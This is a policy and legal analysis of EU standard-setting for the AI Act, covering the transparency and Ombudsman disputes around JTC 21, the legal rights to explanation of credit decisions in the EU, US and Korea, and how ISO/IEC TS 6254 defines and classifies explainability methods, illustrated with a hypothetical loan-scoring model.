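Corporate Europe Observatory's count of JTC 21 members missed dozens of experts, since the Commission put the number registered at more than 200 in January 2025. The group also could not confirm every membership that people claimed. It sees no reason to suspect a bias in who reports their membership, but this is doubtful because consultants who sell advice on the AI Act gain much more from advertising a seat on the committee than civil servants do.

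JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness sent the committee's experts a questionnaire in March 2025. According to the European Commission, the results show that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of the experts. Only people with access to the committee's internal platform can read the results, and the Commission gave neither the share for each category nor the response rate. Two months before the questionnaire, the Commission had acknowledged in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that industry was still the majority.

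The answer may depend on whether consultants count as industry. If all 24 consultants in Corporate Europe Observatory's count were classed as independents, industry's share would fall from 55% to 38%. Outsiders can't tell whether this explains the difference without the questionnaire's detailed results.

### Two court rulings and the price of a standard

The EU's Court of Justice has twice ruled on the legal status of harmonised standards. In *James Elliott Construction*, an October 2016 case that began as an Irish dispute over building materials, the Court held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law even though a private organisation writes it. It also held that the Commission must subject the drafting to "detailed monitoring" and confirm that the final draft complies before publishing the standard's reference.

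The Commission says it responded by revising its template for standardisation requests and writing guidance for the officials who check standards. It also moved the citations from the information series of the Official Journal to the legislation series. It lists its handbook on standardisation among the changes, but the edition it cites dates from 2015, a year before the ruling.

The second case, *Public.Resource.Org*, is the March 2024 toy safety ruling on public access to harmonised standards. The Commission now accepts that it must disclose standards that form part of EU law.

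CEN and CENELEC still hold rights in the texts and sell them through their national members. EN 18286 became part of EU law when the Official Journal cited it in October 2026, so by the Commission's reasoning people can now request it from the Commission instead of buying it. That reasoning does not apply to ISO/IEC TS 6254, which is not a harmonised standard, so an applicant who wanted to know what experts consider a good explanation would still have to buy it.

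Draft standards are harder to get. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) is free to read, but it describes all ongoing projects as confidential and refers readers to their national standards body for details.

### The complaint to the European Ombudsman

When Corporate Europe Observatory first questioned the Commission about this secrecy, the Commission replied that it "is not responsible for the content" that CEN and CENELEC produce. In May 2025 the Observatory asked for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and the agendas and minutes of one working group. The Commission said it had no documents showing the affiliations and did not receive the agendas and minutes directly.

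The group had already complained to the Ombudsman by the time it got that answer, on 16 July 2025. It argued that the Commission must make sure harmonised standards are drafted openly and accountably, because they are part of EU law. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, open up minutes and working documents, and ensure a better balance of interests. It based these demands on the rules for the Commission's own expert groups.

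The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025 with a letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, in which she asked the Commission 13 questions. She wrote that the Commission's denial of responsibility was difficult to reconcile with the case law. She also noted that CEN and CENELEC would have to make not only technical choices but also "broader discretionary choices" about safety and fundamental rights.

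In its reply of 12 February 2026, the European Commission accepted responsibility for monitoring the work and checking the result, but not for the technical content. It said that the committee's platform shows which national body appointed each expert, but not their affiliations. It argued that the 2024 ruling does not cover minutes and drafts, because a text has no legal effect before citation. The Commission said that it had to refuse because disclosure would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests.

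The Commission also rejected the rules for expert groups, because they require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest. That would exclude every company that provides AI systems and deprive the committee of their expertise. This is a good argument against copying the rules in full, but it does not apply to publishing the names of the experts' employers. On publishing those names, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN-CENELEC's business model.

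Anjinho followed up on the reply in a letter of 30 April 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. She pointed out that the Court had not decided whether the public interest in disclosure might extend to minutes, agendas and lists of participants, and asked for a meeting about the legal instruments the Commission could use to demand more openness.

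Anjinho decided the case on 25 November 2026. She found no maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and is working to increase civil society's participation. But she encouraged it to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more transparent, and made several suggestions for doing so. The European Ombudsman announced the outcome on 27 November as a request for more transparency.

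Corporate Europe Observatory lost on the main finding but got some support for its concerns about secrecy. That support may not change much, because the Ombudsman has no power over CEN and CENELEC, and her suggestions do not bind the Commission.

### Should private committees decide these questions?

The AI Act leaves some large questions open. For example, the risk that remains after a provider's safeguards must be "acceptable", but the Act does not define the word. A standards committee may therefore have to decide how many creditworthy people a bank's model can wrongly refuse.

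BEUC's *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) therefore proposes that a Commission scrutiny board check that new laws of this type do not delegate lawmaking to standards bodies. In *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act*, the Weizenbaum Institute is sceptical of consultation through the AI Act's AI Board and Advisory Forum. Their input is not binding, which in the institute's view allows large corporations to dominate.

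There is a serious case for the present system, because much of the technical knowledge is in companies. Someone who has built credit models knows which explanation methods give a different answer each time they run, and few legislators do. Companies are also the main users of the standards, as the Commission points out, so a text written without them might be impossible to follow.

The procedure also gives minorities some protection. A committee has to try to resolve sustained objections, and anyone can comment on a draft through a national body during the enquiry. Both safeguards depend on someone knowing about the draft and having time to read it. The accelerated procedure weakens the right to comment, because JTC 21 can leave the comments for the next version.

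Finally, the Commission checks the work, and seven of its officials are registered as observers in JTC 21. For the AI Act standards, it relies on its own staff instead of the outside consultants it has often used. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems, including with the level of detail in the requirements. If the Commission cites a standard that falls short of the law, a member state or the European Parliament can object, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

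This check is strongest where the law is specific. The Commission says it can't interfere in technical content that matches the legal requirements, and many different limits could fit a word like "acceptable". The case for the present system justifies giving companies a large role, but not keeping that role secret. JTC 21 could publish the names of its experts' employers and still keep all of these safeguards.

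### Has a civil society group changed a draft?

Civil society participants told Corporate Europe Observatory that they are making a positive difference, but no public record shows that a consumer group, trade union or civil society organisation got a particular clause changed. Minutes and working documents are confidential, so such a change may have happened without outsiders hearing about it.

The best-documented dispute is over ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard. According to an expert who sat on both committees, American interests and large technology companies pushed JTC 21 to adopt it as the quality management standard for the AI Act. A Microsoft employee had edited the international text and was also editing the European one. Other experts objected that the standard did not fit the Act, and JTC 21 eventually agreed to review it line by line and depart from it where necessary.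 The dispute delayed the work by more than a year.

JTC 21's experts also challenged the definition of risk in the ISO and IEC standards. ISO defines risk in terms of the organisation, while the AI Act is about risk to health, safety and fundamental rights. Under ISO's definition, a company could have weighed harm to people against its own profit. The expert said that nobody had questioned this in SC 42 until it came up in JTC 21. The objectors changed the course of the work, but this is weak evidence that civil society was responsible, because the expert did not say who they were and the Commission had also found ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable.

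### What this means for explainability

The applicant whom the bank refused has a lot to gain from a strict requirement on explanations, while the provider and the bank would have to pay for it. But she is the least likely of the three to take part in writing the standard.

A working group often starts with an open call for contributions. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time, says companies submit their internal policies because a standard close to those policies is easier to follow. The company that built the bank's model might already produce charts that show its developers how each input affects the score. If it offered that practice as a first draft, the committee would start with an explanation made for developers, and the applicant would have no document of her own to submit.

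Companies also have a reason to prefer recommendations ("should") to requirements ("shall"). The expert who sat on both committees said that requirements cost industry a lot of money, and that lobbying had often kept ISO and IEC standards as recommendations. If a standard only recommended giving each applicant the main reasons for a decision, providers would not have to give them.

Some affected people have less representation than she does. ANEC can speak for her because she is a consumer, and ETUC has an interest in people whom hiring tools reject. A person refused a welfare benefit or a visa does not fit clearly into any of the four categories that the EU funds. Equinet may take up such a case if it involves discrimination, but it does not have the same status.

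SC 42 gives consumer bodies no automatic seat, but a committee can still consider people who are absent. ISO/IEC TS 6254, for example, discusses what a loan applicant needs. However, it is easier to recognise that applicants need reasons than to require companies to provide them.

The Commission's checklist for reviewing standards calls for reproducible tests that can show compliance objectively. If a consumer group wanted a harmonised standard to require that ordinary people can understand a refusal letter, it would have to propose a way to test this and probably pay for trials to show that the test works. A large software company may already employ people who run such trials.

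## What does the law say about explanation, and what must the standards add?

The applicant has legal rights whether or not a standard exists. The AI Act puts duties on the software company that built the scoring model and on the bank that uses it, and it lets her ask the bank for an explanation. EU data protection law had already given her a similar right, and in 2025 the EU's Court of Justice spelled out what that right includes. None of these laws prescribes a technique for producing explanations or a measurable level of quality, which leaves both for the standards to specify. The European draft standard on transparency should cover most of this, but it is the least advanced of a set of three.

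### Article 13: what the software company owes the bank

Article 13 requires the provider to make a high-risk system "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 13* reproduces the text with its new starting date, which is 2 December 2027 for the credit model. The 2026 amendment changed the date but not the wording of this requirement.

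The provider must also supply instructions for use that the deployer can understand. These must cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks, oversight measures and logging. Two of the required items concern explanation directly: the system's technical ability to provide information that helps explain its output, and information that helps the deployer interpret that output. Both begin with "where applicable", so a company whose model has no explanation function could argue that the first does not apply.

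The Act does not define "sufficiently". In its instructions, the software company might tell the bank that the score estimates the risk of default, how often the estimate is wrong, and that it is unreliable for people with no credit history. The company could call that sufficient, but the bank might reply that it still can't tell why this applicant scored 0.62. Either way, the information required by Article 13 goes to the bank and not to the applicant.

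### Does Article 13 require explanation techniques?

The information the loan officer needs depends on what it means to "interpret" an output. A nurse who reads 39 degrees on a thermometer knows that the patient has a fever, but not what caused it. If interpreting means only this, the loan officer needs to know what 0.62 stands for and how far to trust it. If it means more, she also needs to know what produced the number.

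Cecilia Panigutti and colleagues took a position close to the modest reading in *The role of explainable AI in the context of the AI Act* (2023). They argued that the Act neither requires explainable AI techniques nor bans opaque models, and that it relies on documentation and human oversight instead. They also noted the limits of the techniques, which were still a subject of research. Several of them worked for the European Commission, and one, Gabriele Mazzini, was a lead drafter of the original proposal. They were therefore well informed about what the Commission intended, but Parliament and the Council later changed the text.

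In *Metrics, Explainability and the European AI Act Proposal* (2022), Francesco Sovrano and colleagues had instead read the same proposal as containing explainability obligations, and they worked out what a metric for those obligations should look like. The case for this reading is that Article 13 requires that the bank be able to interpret the system's output. If the bank cannot interpret an opaque model's output without an explanation, the provider has to supply one or use a simpler model. Recital 27 of the final Act gives some support, since it describes transparency as allowing "appropriate traceability and explainability", but a recital only helps to interpret the articles and cannot create a duty.

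The drafting history supports the interpretation by Panigutti and colleagues. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed that providers use all technical means available in the state of the art to make outputs interpretable. It also wanted deployers to be able to explain decisions to the people affected. The final Article 13 contains neither provision. A court could reasonably infer that the legislators considered and rejected a general duty to use explanation techniques.

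Practitioners still describe Article 13 as requiring more than it does. *Transparency requirements for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), from VDE, a German engineering association that sells services on the AI Act, concludes that the article requires "clear explanations", but it requires only clear information. The paper also borrows a definition of transparency from a report on software testing, "level of accessibility to the algorithm and data used". Under that definition, a software company could be fully transparent just by handing over every parameter.

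The wording of Article 13 does not itself require a provider to use an explanation technique, but whether the provider can comply without one depends on the model. Good instructions may be enough for a points table. If a model's inputs interact in complicated ways, an explanation technique may be the easiest way to show that the bank can interpret the output. A standard could state which models need one.

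### Article 14: what the loan officer must be able to do

Article 14 also requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 14*, this oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider can build oversight measures into the product or specify measures for the bank to carry out. Article 26 requires the bank to assign the oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

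Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. For interpretation, the Act gives the available "tools and methods" as an example of what to take into account, but doesn't name any. These requirements apply only "as appropriate and proportionate". *Human oversight of AI systems*, from the legal commentary In Principle, finds the Act's aims here clear but the specific duties of the companies involved much less so.

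Article 14 provides a better reason to explain individual decisions than Article 13 does. Suppose a loan officer reviews the decision to refuse the applicant a loan. To overrule it, she needs a reason to think the score of 0.62 is wrong for this person, and she can't get one from the number alone. She would have one if she could see that the score rests on a missed payment the bank recorded by mistake.

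But an explanation can also mislead the officer who relies on it. *Explainability in AI Policies* (Nannini, Balayn and Smith, 2023) cites studies in which people misinterpreted explanations, read them as confirming what they already believed, or accepted the figures uncritically. A neat chart might make an officer more confident in approving a wrong refusal. The Act does not specify how many wrong scores an overseer should be able to catch, so a provider has no figure to test its oversight measures against.

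### Article 86: what the applicant can ask of the bank

Article 86 gives the applicant her own right to an explanation. It covers most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, including credit scoring, and applies when the deployer, here the bank, bases a decision on the system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on her, and she must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then obtain from the bank "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

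The bank, not the software company, owes her this explanation. The right also covers decisions in which a person took part, so it is wider than the traditional scope of data protection law. But an account of "the main elements of the decision" does not necessarily explain how the model produced its score. The bank could write that a model scored her application, that the score was over the limit and that its policy is to refuse such applications. That would describe the system's role accurately but leave her knowing no more than before. Under Recital 171, the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights. This weighs against such a thin answer, because she could hardly contest a score without knowing what went into it.

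To explain its decision to the applicant properly, the bank needs information about the model that only the software company may have. Article 13 obliges the company to help the bank interpret the output. The Parliament's version would also have obliged it to help the bank explain decisions to applicants, but the final text does not. A careful bank will require that help in its contract with the company.

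In *The right to an explanation in practice* (2025), Ljubiša Metikoš and Jef Ausloos examined how courts and data protection authorities across the EU had applied the GDPR's right to an explanation. They found unsettled questions about its scope, its content and how to balance it against other interests, and argued that Article 86 of the AI Act raises many of the same questions.

Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right to an explanation. Other EU law already provides much of that right when a lender refuses a loan.

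### The GDPR and the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* ruling

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, has applied since 2018. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them, and about the likely consequences. These decisions, covered by Article 22, are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Lawyers argued for years about whether this entitlement amounted to a right to an explanation. Nannini and colleagues thought the wording set no baseline for the type or sufficiency of explanations and came close to "an illusion of remedy".

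The Court of Justice answered much of this on 27 February 2025, in Case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. She asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached its assessment, and it withheld the details, claiming trade secrecy.

The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data to obtain the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell a person how far different data about her would have changed the result. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

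This ruling helps the applicant considerably. The bank refuses everyone who scores above 0.50, so its decision is fully automated. Even if a loan officer signed each refusal, the applicant could rely on the Court's *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, which treats producing a credit score as itself an automated decision when the lender draws strongly on the score. The bank could tell her that a debt ratio ten percentage points lower would have brought her score below the limit.

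A letter could still mention only her debt ratio and leave out her missed payments, even if those raised her score the most. The words "actually applied" suggest that the Court would not accept a letter that omits the main factor. The Court did not say how many factors a letter must mention, or how anyone should verify that a stated change would have altered the outcome.

The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, adds a right to request human intervention when a lender's assessment of a consumer involves automated processing of personal data. This right applies even if the processing is only partly automated, and it includes a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment and of the logic and risks of the processing. With these two laws in place, Article 86 may add little for refused borrowers. It will probably matter more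 to job applicants, whom human recruiters often reject with a model's help.

### How the United States and South Korea do it

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusals since the 1970s, under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B. A lender must notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a completed application, and either state its reasons or tell her she can ask for them. The reasons must be specific and include the principal ones. Regulation B expressly prohibits telling an applicant only that she failed to reach a qualifying score.

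The official commentary on the rule is unusually concrete. It advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant, and it requires the reasons to come from factors the system actually scored. To find them, the lender can, for example, compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who narrowly passed, and name the factors on which she fell furthest short. Other methods are acceptable if they give substantially similar results. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against her.

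This works well for a points table. A machine-learning model may have no separate points for each factor, so the lender has to estimate each input's contribution. Different estimation methods can produce different principal reasons. Regulation B has no exception for models that are hard to explain.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and counts loan screening as a high-impact use of AI. A business that provides high-impact AI must have a plan for explaining the final result, the main criteria behind it and, in outline, the training data. The duty applies only as far as is technically feasible, so a bank with an opaque model could argue that it has explained as much as it can. In the United States, that argument would not excuse failing to give a reason.

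The table shows how the laws would apply to four letters the bank might send, if the Korean duty covers the bank. "Probably" marks an interpretation of a law's wording that no court has confirmed.

| The letter contains | GDPR after the 2025 ruling | AI Act, Article 86 | US Regulation B | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the score and the limit | Probably too little | Probably too little | Too little | Probably too little |
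| The model's full formula | Too little | Probably too little | Too little without the principal reasons | Probably too little |
| The principal reasons | Probably enough, if intelligible | Probably enough, with the system's role | Enough, if specific and accurate | Probably enough, with an outline of the training data |
| The change in her data that would have reversed the refusal | Can be enough | Unclear | Too little without the principal reasons | Unclear |

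The American rule is the most precise about what an explanation must contain because it covers one kind of decision. The AI Act covers exam grading, border control and credit in the same articles. No single list of reasons would suit all of them, so the Act leaves the detail to standards.

### What the Commission asked the standards to supply

The Commission's 2023 standardisation request, updated in 2025, dealt with transparency and human oversight under separate headings. On transparency, the Commission asked for specifications for design solutions that let users understand the output and use it appropriately, and for the instructions that come with a system. The instructions had to distinguish the needs of professional users from those of other users. On human oversight, the Commission asked for measures for the provider to build in and for the user to carry out, so that people can understand,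 monitor, interpret and influence the system. It left the methods and any limits to the committee.

The presumption of conformity for high-risk systems covers the requirements on the system, including Articles 13 and 14, but not Article 86. A bank that buys a model built to a harmonised standard therefore gets no presumption that its letters to applicants satisfy Article 86.

### The three drafts of prEN 18229

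JTC 21, the European AI committee, is answering this part of the request with a series called the *AI trustworthiness framework*. The series has been renumbered, and many catalogues are out of date. In February 2026, ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) still listed the old two-part plan, with logging, transparency and human oversight in Part 1 and accuracy and robustness in Part 2. In March, the Serbian standards body registered a Part 3 on transparency and human oversight, according to ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-3* (2026). By July each subject had its own part, according to Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's government.

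| Part | Subject | Stage | Free to read | Price of the draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logging | Enquiry began on 28 May 2026 | Contents, definitions and the start of the requirements | From €90.50 |
| 2 | Transparency | Draft; German edition dated January 2027 | Scope statement | None listed |
| 3 | Human oversight | German comment period ended on 7 October 2026 | Contents list | From €105.20 |

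All three are for every sector and mainly for providers, so none of them is likely to contain rules specific to loans.

Part 1 matters because the bank cannot explain a past decision if it has lost the record. In its free sample, CEN's draft *AI trustworthiness framework* requires a system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life cycle. It defines traceability under the Act as the ability of the provider and the authorities to reconstruct from the logs how the system was functioning. The definition does not mention the person affected.

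The sample also shows how a standard can turn a broad duty into something an assessor can check. The provider must answer set questions about the harm the system could cause, starting with whether any of it is irreversible. If so, the provider must keep the logs until the harm can be identified and attributed. Harm includes interference with fundamental rights, so a discriminatory loan refusal would count, though people could disagree about whether it is irreversible. The free text stops in the middle of this table, and the remaining requirements are for sale. According to the contents list, the only clause devoted to recording input data covers remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. The general clauses behind the paywall therefore determine whether the bank's logs must contain the applicant's four inputs.

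A buyer would also need other documents, because Part 1 relies on the standards for quality management, risk management and, at international level, AI system logging (ISO/IEC 24970). Smith (2026) says in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international text supplies the technical content and the European text fits it to the AI Act.

Part 2 should settle what "sufficiently transparent" means, but only its scope is public. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes that scope in two sentences, which list terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance on transparency but don't mention explanations. DIN, the German standards body, lists an edition of Part 2 dated January 2027, still under the old title. DIN's edition of Part 3 came out about a month before its cover date, so the public draft of Part 2 may appear in December 2026. That would leave a year for comments, revision,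 publication and citation before the credit model has to comply.

Part 3 has a clause on interpretation, according to the contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). One half covers helping "designated persons" interpret outputs, and the other covers training material for them. These are the people assigned to oversee the system, such as the loan officer. Judging from the page numbers, the clause takes up about one page of a 29-page document. The draft also has a section on testing for automation bias, which could become the first European requirement to check whether overseers catch a model's mistakes. The full text of both passages is for sale, and British readers can also read the draft through a link on BSI's comment page, *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*.

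The drafts can still change a great deal. The quality management standard, EN 18286, initially failed its enquiry. ETUC reports that it fell short on both the number of countries in favour and the weighted vote, and that it drew 1,288 comments.

Until the harmonised standards are approved, providers can work from other texts. The Spanish AI supervision agency, AESIA, has published a non-binding transparency guideline for this period. In August 2026, DIN released *Application-Oriented Transparency Requirements for AI Systems*, a free 78-page DIN SPEC, which is a type of document that a small group can agree without the full consensus process. Neither document gives providers the presumption of conformity.

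### The gaps found in 2023 and what has filled them

Nannini and colleagues checked how far public policy on explainability reflected the research. They compared the themes in official communications, reports, laws and standards from the EU, the US and the UK since 2018, both with each other and with the scientific literature. They found that policies often relied on "coarse notions and requirements for explanations". They suggested this was because governments saw explanations mainly as a tool for managing risk, and because nobody agreed on what made an explanation valid or how feasible it was to provide one. Their recommendations covered the definition, feasibility and usability of explanations, and who should be accountable for them.

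Work on definitions has advanced the most. In 2025 ISO and IEC published TS 6254, on explainability, and ISO/IEC 12792, which classifies the kinds of information that make a system transparent. The legal requirements are also clearer, at least in the EU, because the Court has ruled that disclosing only a formula is not enough and has described a kind of explanation that could be.

Article 86 makes the bank accountable to the applicant, but the Act does not clearly require the software company to give the bank what it needs to explain a decision. The Court requires explanations to be intelligible but does not say how to test whether ordinary readers understand them. Part 3 of prEN 18229 may help with explanations for overseers, who, unlike applicants, are trained staff.

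There has been the least progress on feasibility. Korean law makes an exception for explanations that are technically infeasible, American law does not, and the AI Act leaves the question open with the terms "where applicable" and "appropriate". There is still no agreed way for a provider to show that its explanation is as accurate as the state of the art allows, or for a bank that receives the explanation to reject it.

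## How do published standards define explainability and classify the ways to provide it?

JTC 21 has not finished its drafts on transparency and human oversight, so companies that want agreed guidance on explanations have to use other documents, the most detailed of which is ISO/IEC TS 6254. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (2024), a review of the legal requirements in Europe and partly in Germany, found the AI Act vague on what "sufficiently" transparent and explainable means, and referred to TS 6254, then a committee draft, for more detail. The finished document has definitions, a way to work out what kind of explanation a person needs, and a long catalogue of methods, but no way to measure what is sufficient.

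### Explanation and interpretation in TS 6254

Explainability, as ISO/IEC define it, concerns the reasons for a system's behaviour. Several of the other definitions spell out "behaviour" and "reasons".

Behaviour is any observable effect of the system's decision process. It can be a single refusal or a pattern across thousands of decisions, such as a higher refusal rate in one city than in another. An explanation is local if it describes how the model arrived at one prediction, and global if it describes how the model arrives at predictions in general. The applicant whom the bank refused wants a local explanation, while a regulator who suspects discrimination needs a global one.

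TS 6254 defines a decision as whatever the AI system produces to fulfil its task. If the credit model's task is to estimate risk, its decision is the score of 0.62. The refusal comes from the bank's own rule about scores above 0.50, so the bank could fully explain the model's decision without explaining why the limit is 0.50.

Reasons are either rationales or justifications. A rationale for a single decision identifies one or more causes that affected the system's decision process. A justification is information "sufficient to choose a given decision" from the possible outcomes, and it involves no assumption about what affected the system. An explanation is a rationale or justification expressed in a way that humans can understand.

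An interpretation is the result of a human understanding a rationale or a justification. People can reach one by reading an explanation or by examining the system directly. For example, a loan officer who works through a points table and sees why an applicant failed has reached an interpretation without being given an explanation. ISO/IEC therefore count methods that make a system easier to read as explainability methods, even if they produce no explanations.

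This definition is relevant to the dispute over what it means to "interpret" an output under Article 13 of the AI Act. On the modest reading, the loan officer only has to know what 0.62 stands for, whereas under TS 6254 she has to understand a reason for the decision. If JTC 21 adopted this definition in its transparency standard, that would support the more demanding reading. However, TS 6254 is not a harmonised standard, and no court has to follow its vocabulary.

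### A sufficient reason that the model did not use

Suppose the applicant has missed three payments and has been in her job for eight months. The bank's lending manual, which predates the model, lets staff refuse anyone with less than a year in their current job. The bank writes to her: "We refused your application because you have been in your job for less than a year."

The applicant can understand this sentence, and under the manual her short time in the job is enough for a refusal. But when an engineer reruns the model with an average applicant's years in the job, her score falls only from 0.62 to 0.61. The missed payments raised the score most.

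Under ISO/IEC's definitions, the bank's letter about her job is still an explanation, because it expresses a justification. A letter about the missed payments would have expressed a rationale. The difference matters to her because, after reading the letter she received, she might wait until she has been in the job for a year, apply again and be refused again. She would also have no reason to check whether the bank had recorded one of the missed payments by mistake.

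ISO/IEC name three objectives for explainability: finding the causes of an incorrect decision, making sure that a system decided for the right reasons, and strengthening confidence in the system. The first two require a rationale. A plausible justification may be enough for the third, even if the system decides on quite different grounds.

There is a case for including justifications, because a definition limited to rationales would have excluded some useful methods. It may be impossible to establish an opaque model's full rationale, and a loan officer reviewing a refusal may only want to know whether there is a sound ground for it. A doctor who recognises an illness from experience gives this kind of justification when they point afterwards to test results that support the diagnosis.

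But an explanation that fits the broad definition may not meet a bank's legal obligations. The EU's Court of Justice requires an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data, and US Regulation B requires the principal reasons for a refusal. The letter about her job would probably meet neither requirement. Anyone who writes a requirement based on TS 6254 should therefore specify a rationale where one is needed, since "explanation" is a broader term.

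### Who needs the explanation, and when

According to the contents list published by ISO/IEC, TS 6254 has separate entries for ten groups of stakeholders: users, developers, product or service providers, platform providers, system integrators, data providers, evaluators, auditors, subjects and relevant authorities. ISO/IEC acknowledge that the groups overlap. For example, they describe a loan applicant as an end user, though the applicant is also subject to the system's decision.

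The examples from medicine show how one person's needs can change with the task. A doctor who wants to overrule an automated diagnosis because it is atypical needs to know what led the system to that result. When the same doctor has to tell a patient about a serious illness, the patient will probably need a simpler explanation. A biologist looking for unknown causes of a disease might study explanations of the same kind of system to find patterns across many patients.

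TS 6254 fits its entries on AI subjects and most of the other groups on a single page, while its catalogue of methods takes up about 25 pages. It is therefore much more useful to a company that already knows what its applicants need than to one that is trying to find out.

The specification next covers the system's life cycle, from inception to retirement. For design, testing and deployment, it separates work on the component that provides explanations from the use of explanations in the rest of the work. In the loan case, the software company would have to build and test a component that produces reasons. Its developers could also use those reasons to find bugs in the model, such as treating people with no credit history as if they had never missed a payment.

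Explanations need attention after release too. When the company retrains the model, reasons that matched the old version may not match the new one. Retiring a model can also cause problems, since the bank may still need it to explain an old score.

### The properties and form of an explanation

The company has to decide what kind of explanation it wants before choosing a method. ISO/IEC list the properties to consider, including the audience's expertise and the scope, completeness and depth of the explanation. The entries in this table are invented to show how much two people's needs can differ for the same model.

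| Property | Developer | Applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Knows statistics and the model | Knows neither |
| Scope | All applicants | Her own refusal |
| Completeness | Every input that affects the score | The few that mattered most |
| Depth | How the model combines missed payments with debt | That her missed payments raised the score |

The other properties are the activity in which someone uses the explanation, the path the reasoning takes, and whether the explanation is explicit or implicit.

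ISO/IEC then list six forms of explanation. The bank could give the effect of the missed payments as a number (they added 0.20 to the score), a bar in a chart or a sentence in a letter. A structured form might be a rule, such as "if missed payments exceed two and the debt ratio exceeds 40%, refuse". An example-based explanation could compare the applicant with a similar borrower who defaulted. With an interactive tool, she could adjust her figures and see how the score changes.

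NIST's *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) similarly classifies an explanation's style by its level of detail, format and degree of interaction. Some systems always give the same kind of explanation, such as a list of reasons with every refusal, while others respond to a person's query. At the deepest level of interaction, the person and the system question each other. Phillips and colleagues knew of no system that could do this in 2021. Chatbots now hold such conversations every day, but a chatbot discussing a credit score may give fluent justifications instead of explaining how the scoring model produced the score.

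Technical constraints narrow the choice further. A method may work only on one kind of model, or may require access to the model's inner workings. If the bank can send data to the software company's model but cannot see inside it, the bank is limited to methods that need only inputs and outputs.

### Four families of methods

ISO/IEC sort explainability methods into four families: empirical analysis, post hoc methods, inherently interpretable components, and architecture- and task-driven methods. The examples here use invented figures and apply one method from each family to the loan model.

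**Empirical analysis** covers experiments on how well a model performs and where it makes errors. One method is ablation, in which developers remove part of a system and measure what changes. The software company could retrain the credit model without one of its four inputs and compare the errors. If the full model misclassifies 12% of past loans, and the rate rises to 19% without missed payments but only to 12.1% without years in the job, the company could drop years in the job with almost no loss of accuracy. The comparison doesn't explain why this applicant scored 0.62. Ablation can also understate an input's importance. If income and debt ratio carry much of the same information, removing either one adds few errors because the model can still use the other.

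**Post hoc methods** analyse a model after its developers have trained it, and can be local or global. Feature attribution, which gives each input a share of the score, is a common local method. An analyst can start with an average applicant, who scores 0.30, and swap in the refused applicant's values one at a time. The order of the swaps turns out to matter:

- If the missed payments go in first, they raise the score from 0.30 to 0.46, and the debt ratio then raises it to 0.60.
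- If the debt ratio goes in first, it raises the score from 0.30 to 0.36, and the missed payments then raise it to 0.60.

Missed payments add either 0.16 or 0.24, because they raise this model's score more when debt is high. One solution is to average each input's effect over all 24 possible orders of the four inputs. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value. It is 0.20 for missed payments and 0.10 for debt ratio. Income and years in the job each add 0.01 in any order. These four values and the starting score of 0.30 add up to the model's score of 0.62.

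These shares depend on whom the refused applicant is compared with. The official commentary on Regulation B suggests a comparison with people who narrowly passed. Those people have scores close to 0.50, so the analyst would divide about 0.12 among the inputs instead of 0.32, and the inputs' order of importance could change.

Another post hoc method is the counterfactual explanation, which Phillips and colleagues describe as the smallest change to the inputs that would change the prediction. The Court of Justice suggested that a similar explanation could be enough. A counterfactual need not reveal a model's inner workings, so it appeals to companies with trade secrets.

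**Inherently interpretable components** are parts of a system that people can understand as they are. A system made entirely of them needs no separate explanation method. For example, the software company could replace its model with a points table that adds 12 points for each missed payment and 5 for every full ten percentage points of debt ratio. The table would subtract 2 points for each full year in the job and 1 for every €5,000 of income. The bank would then refuse anyone with more than 40 points.

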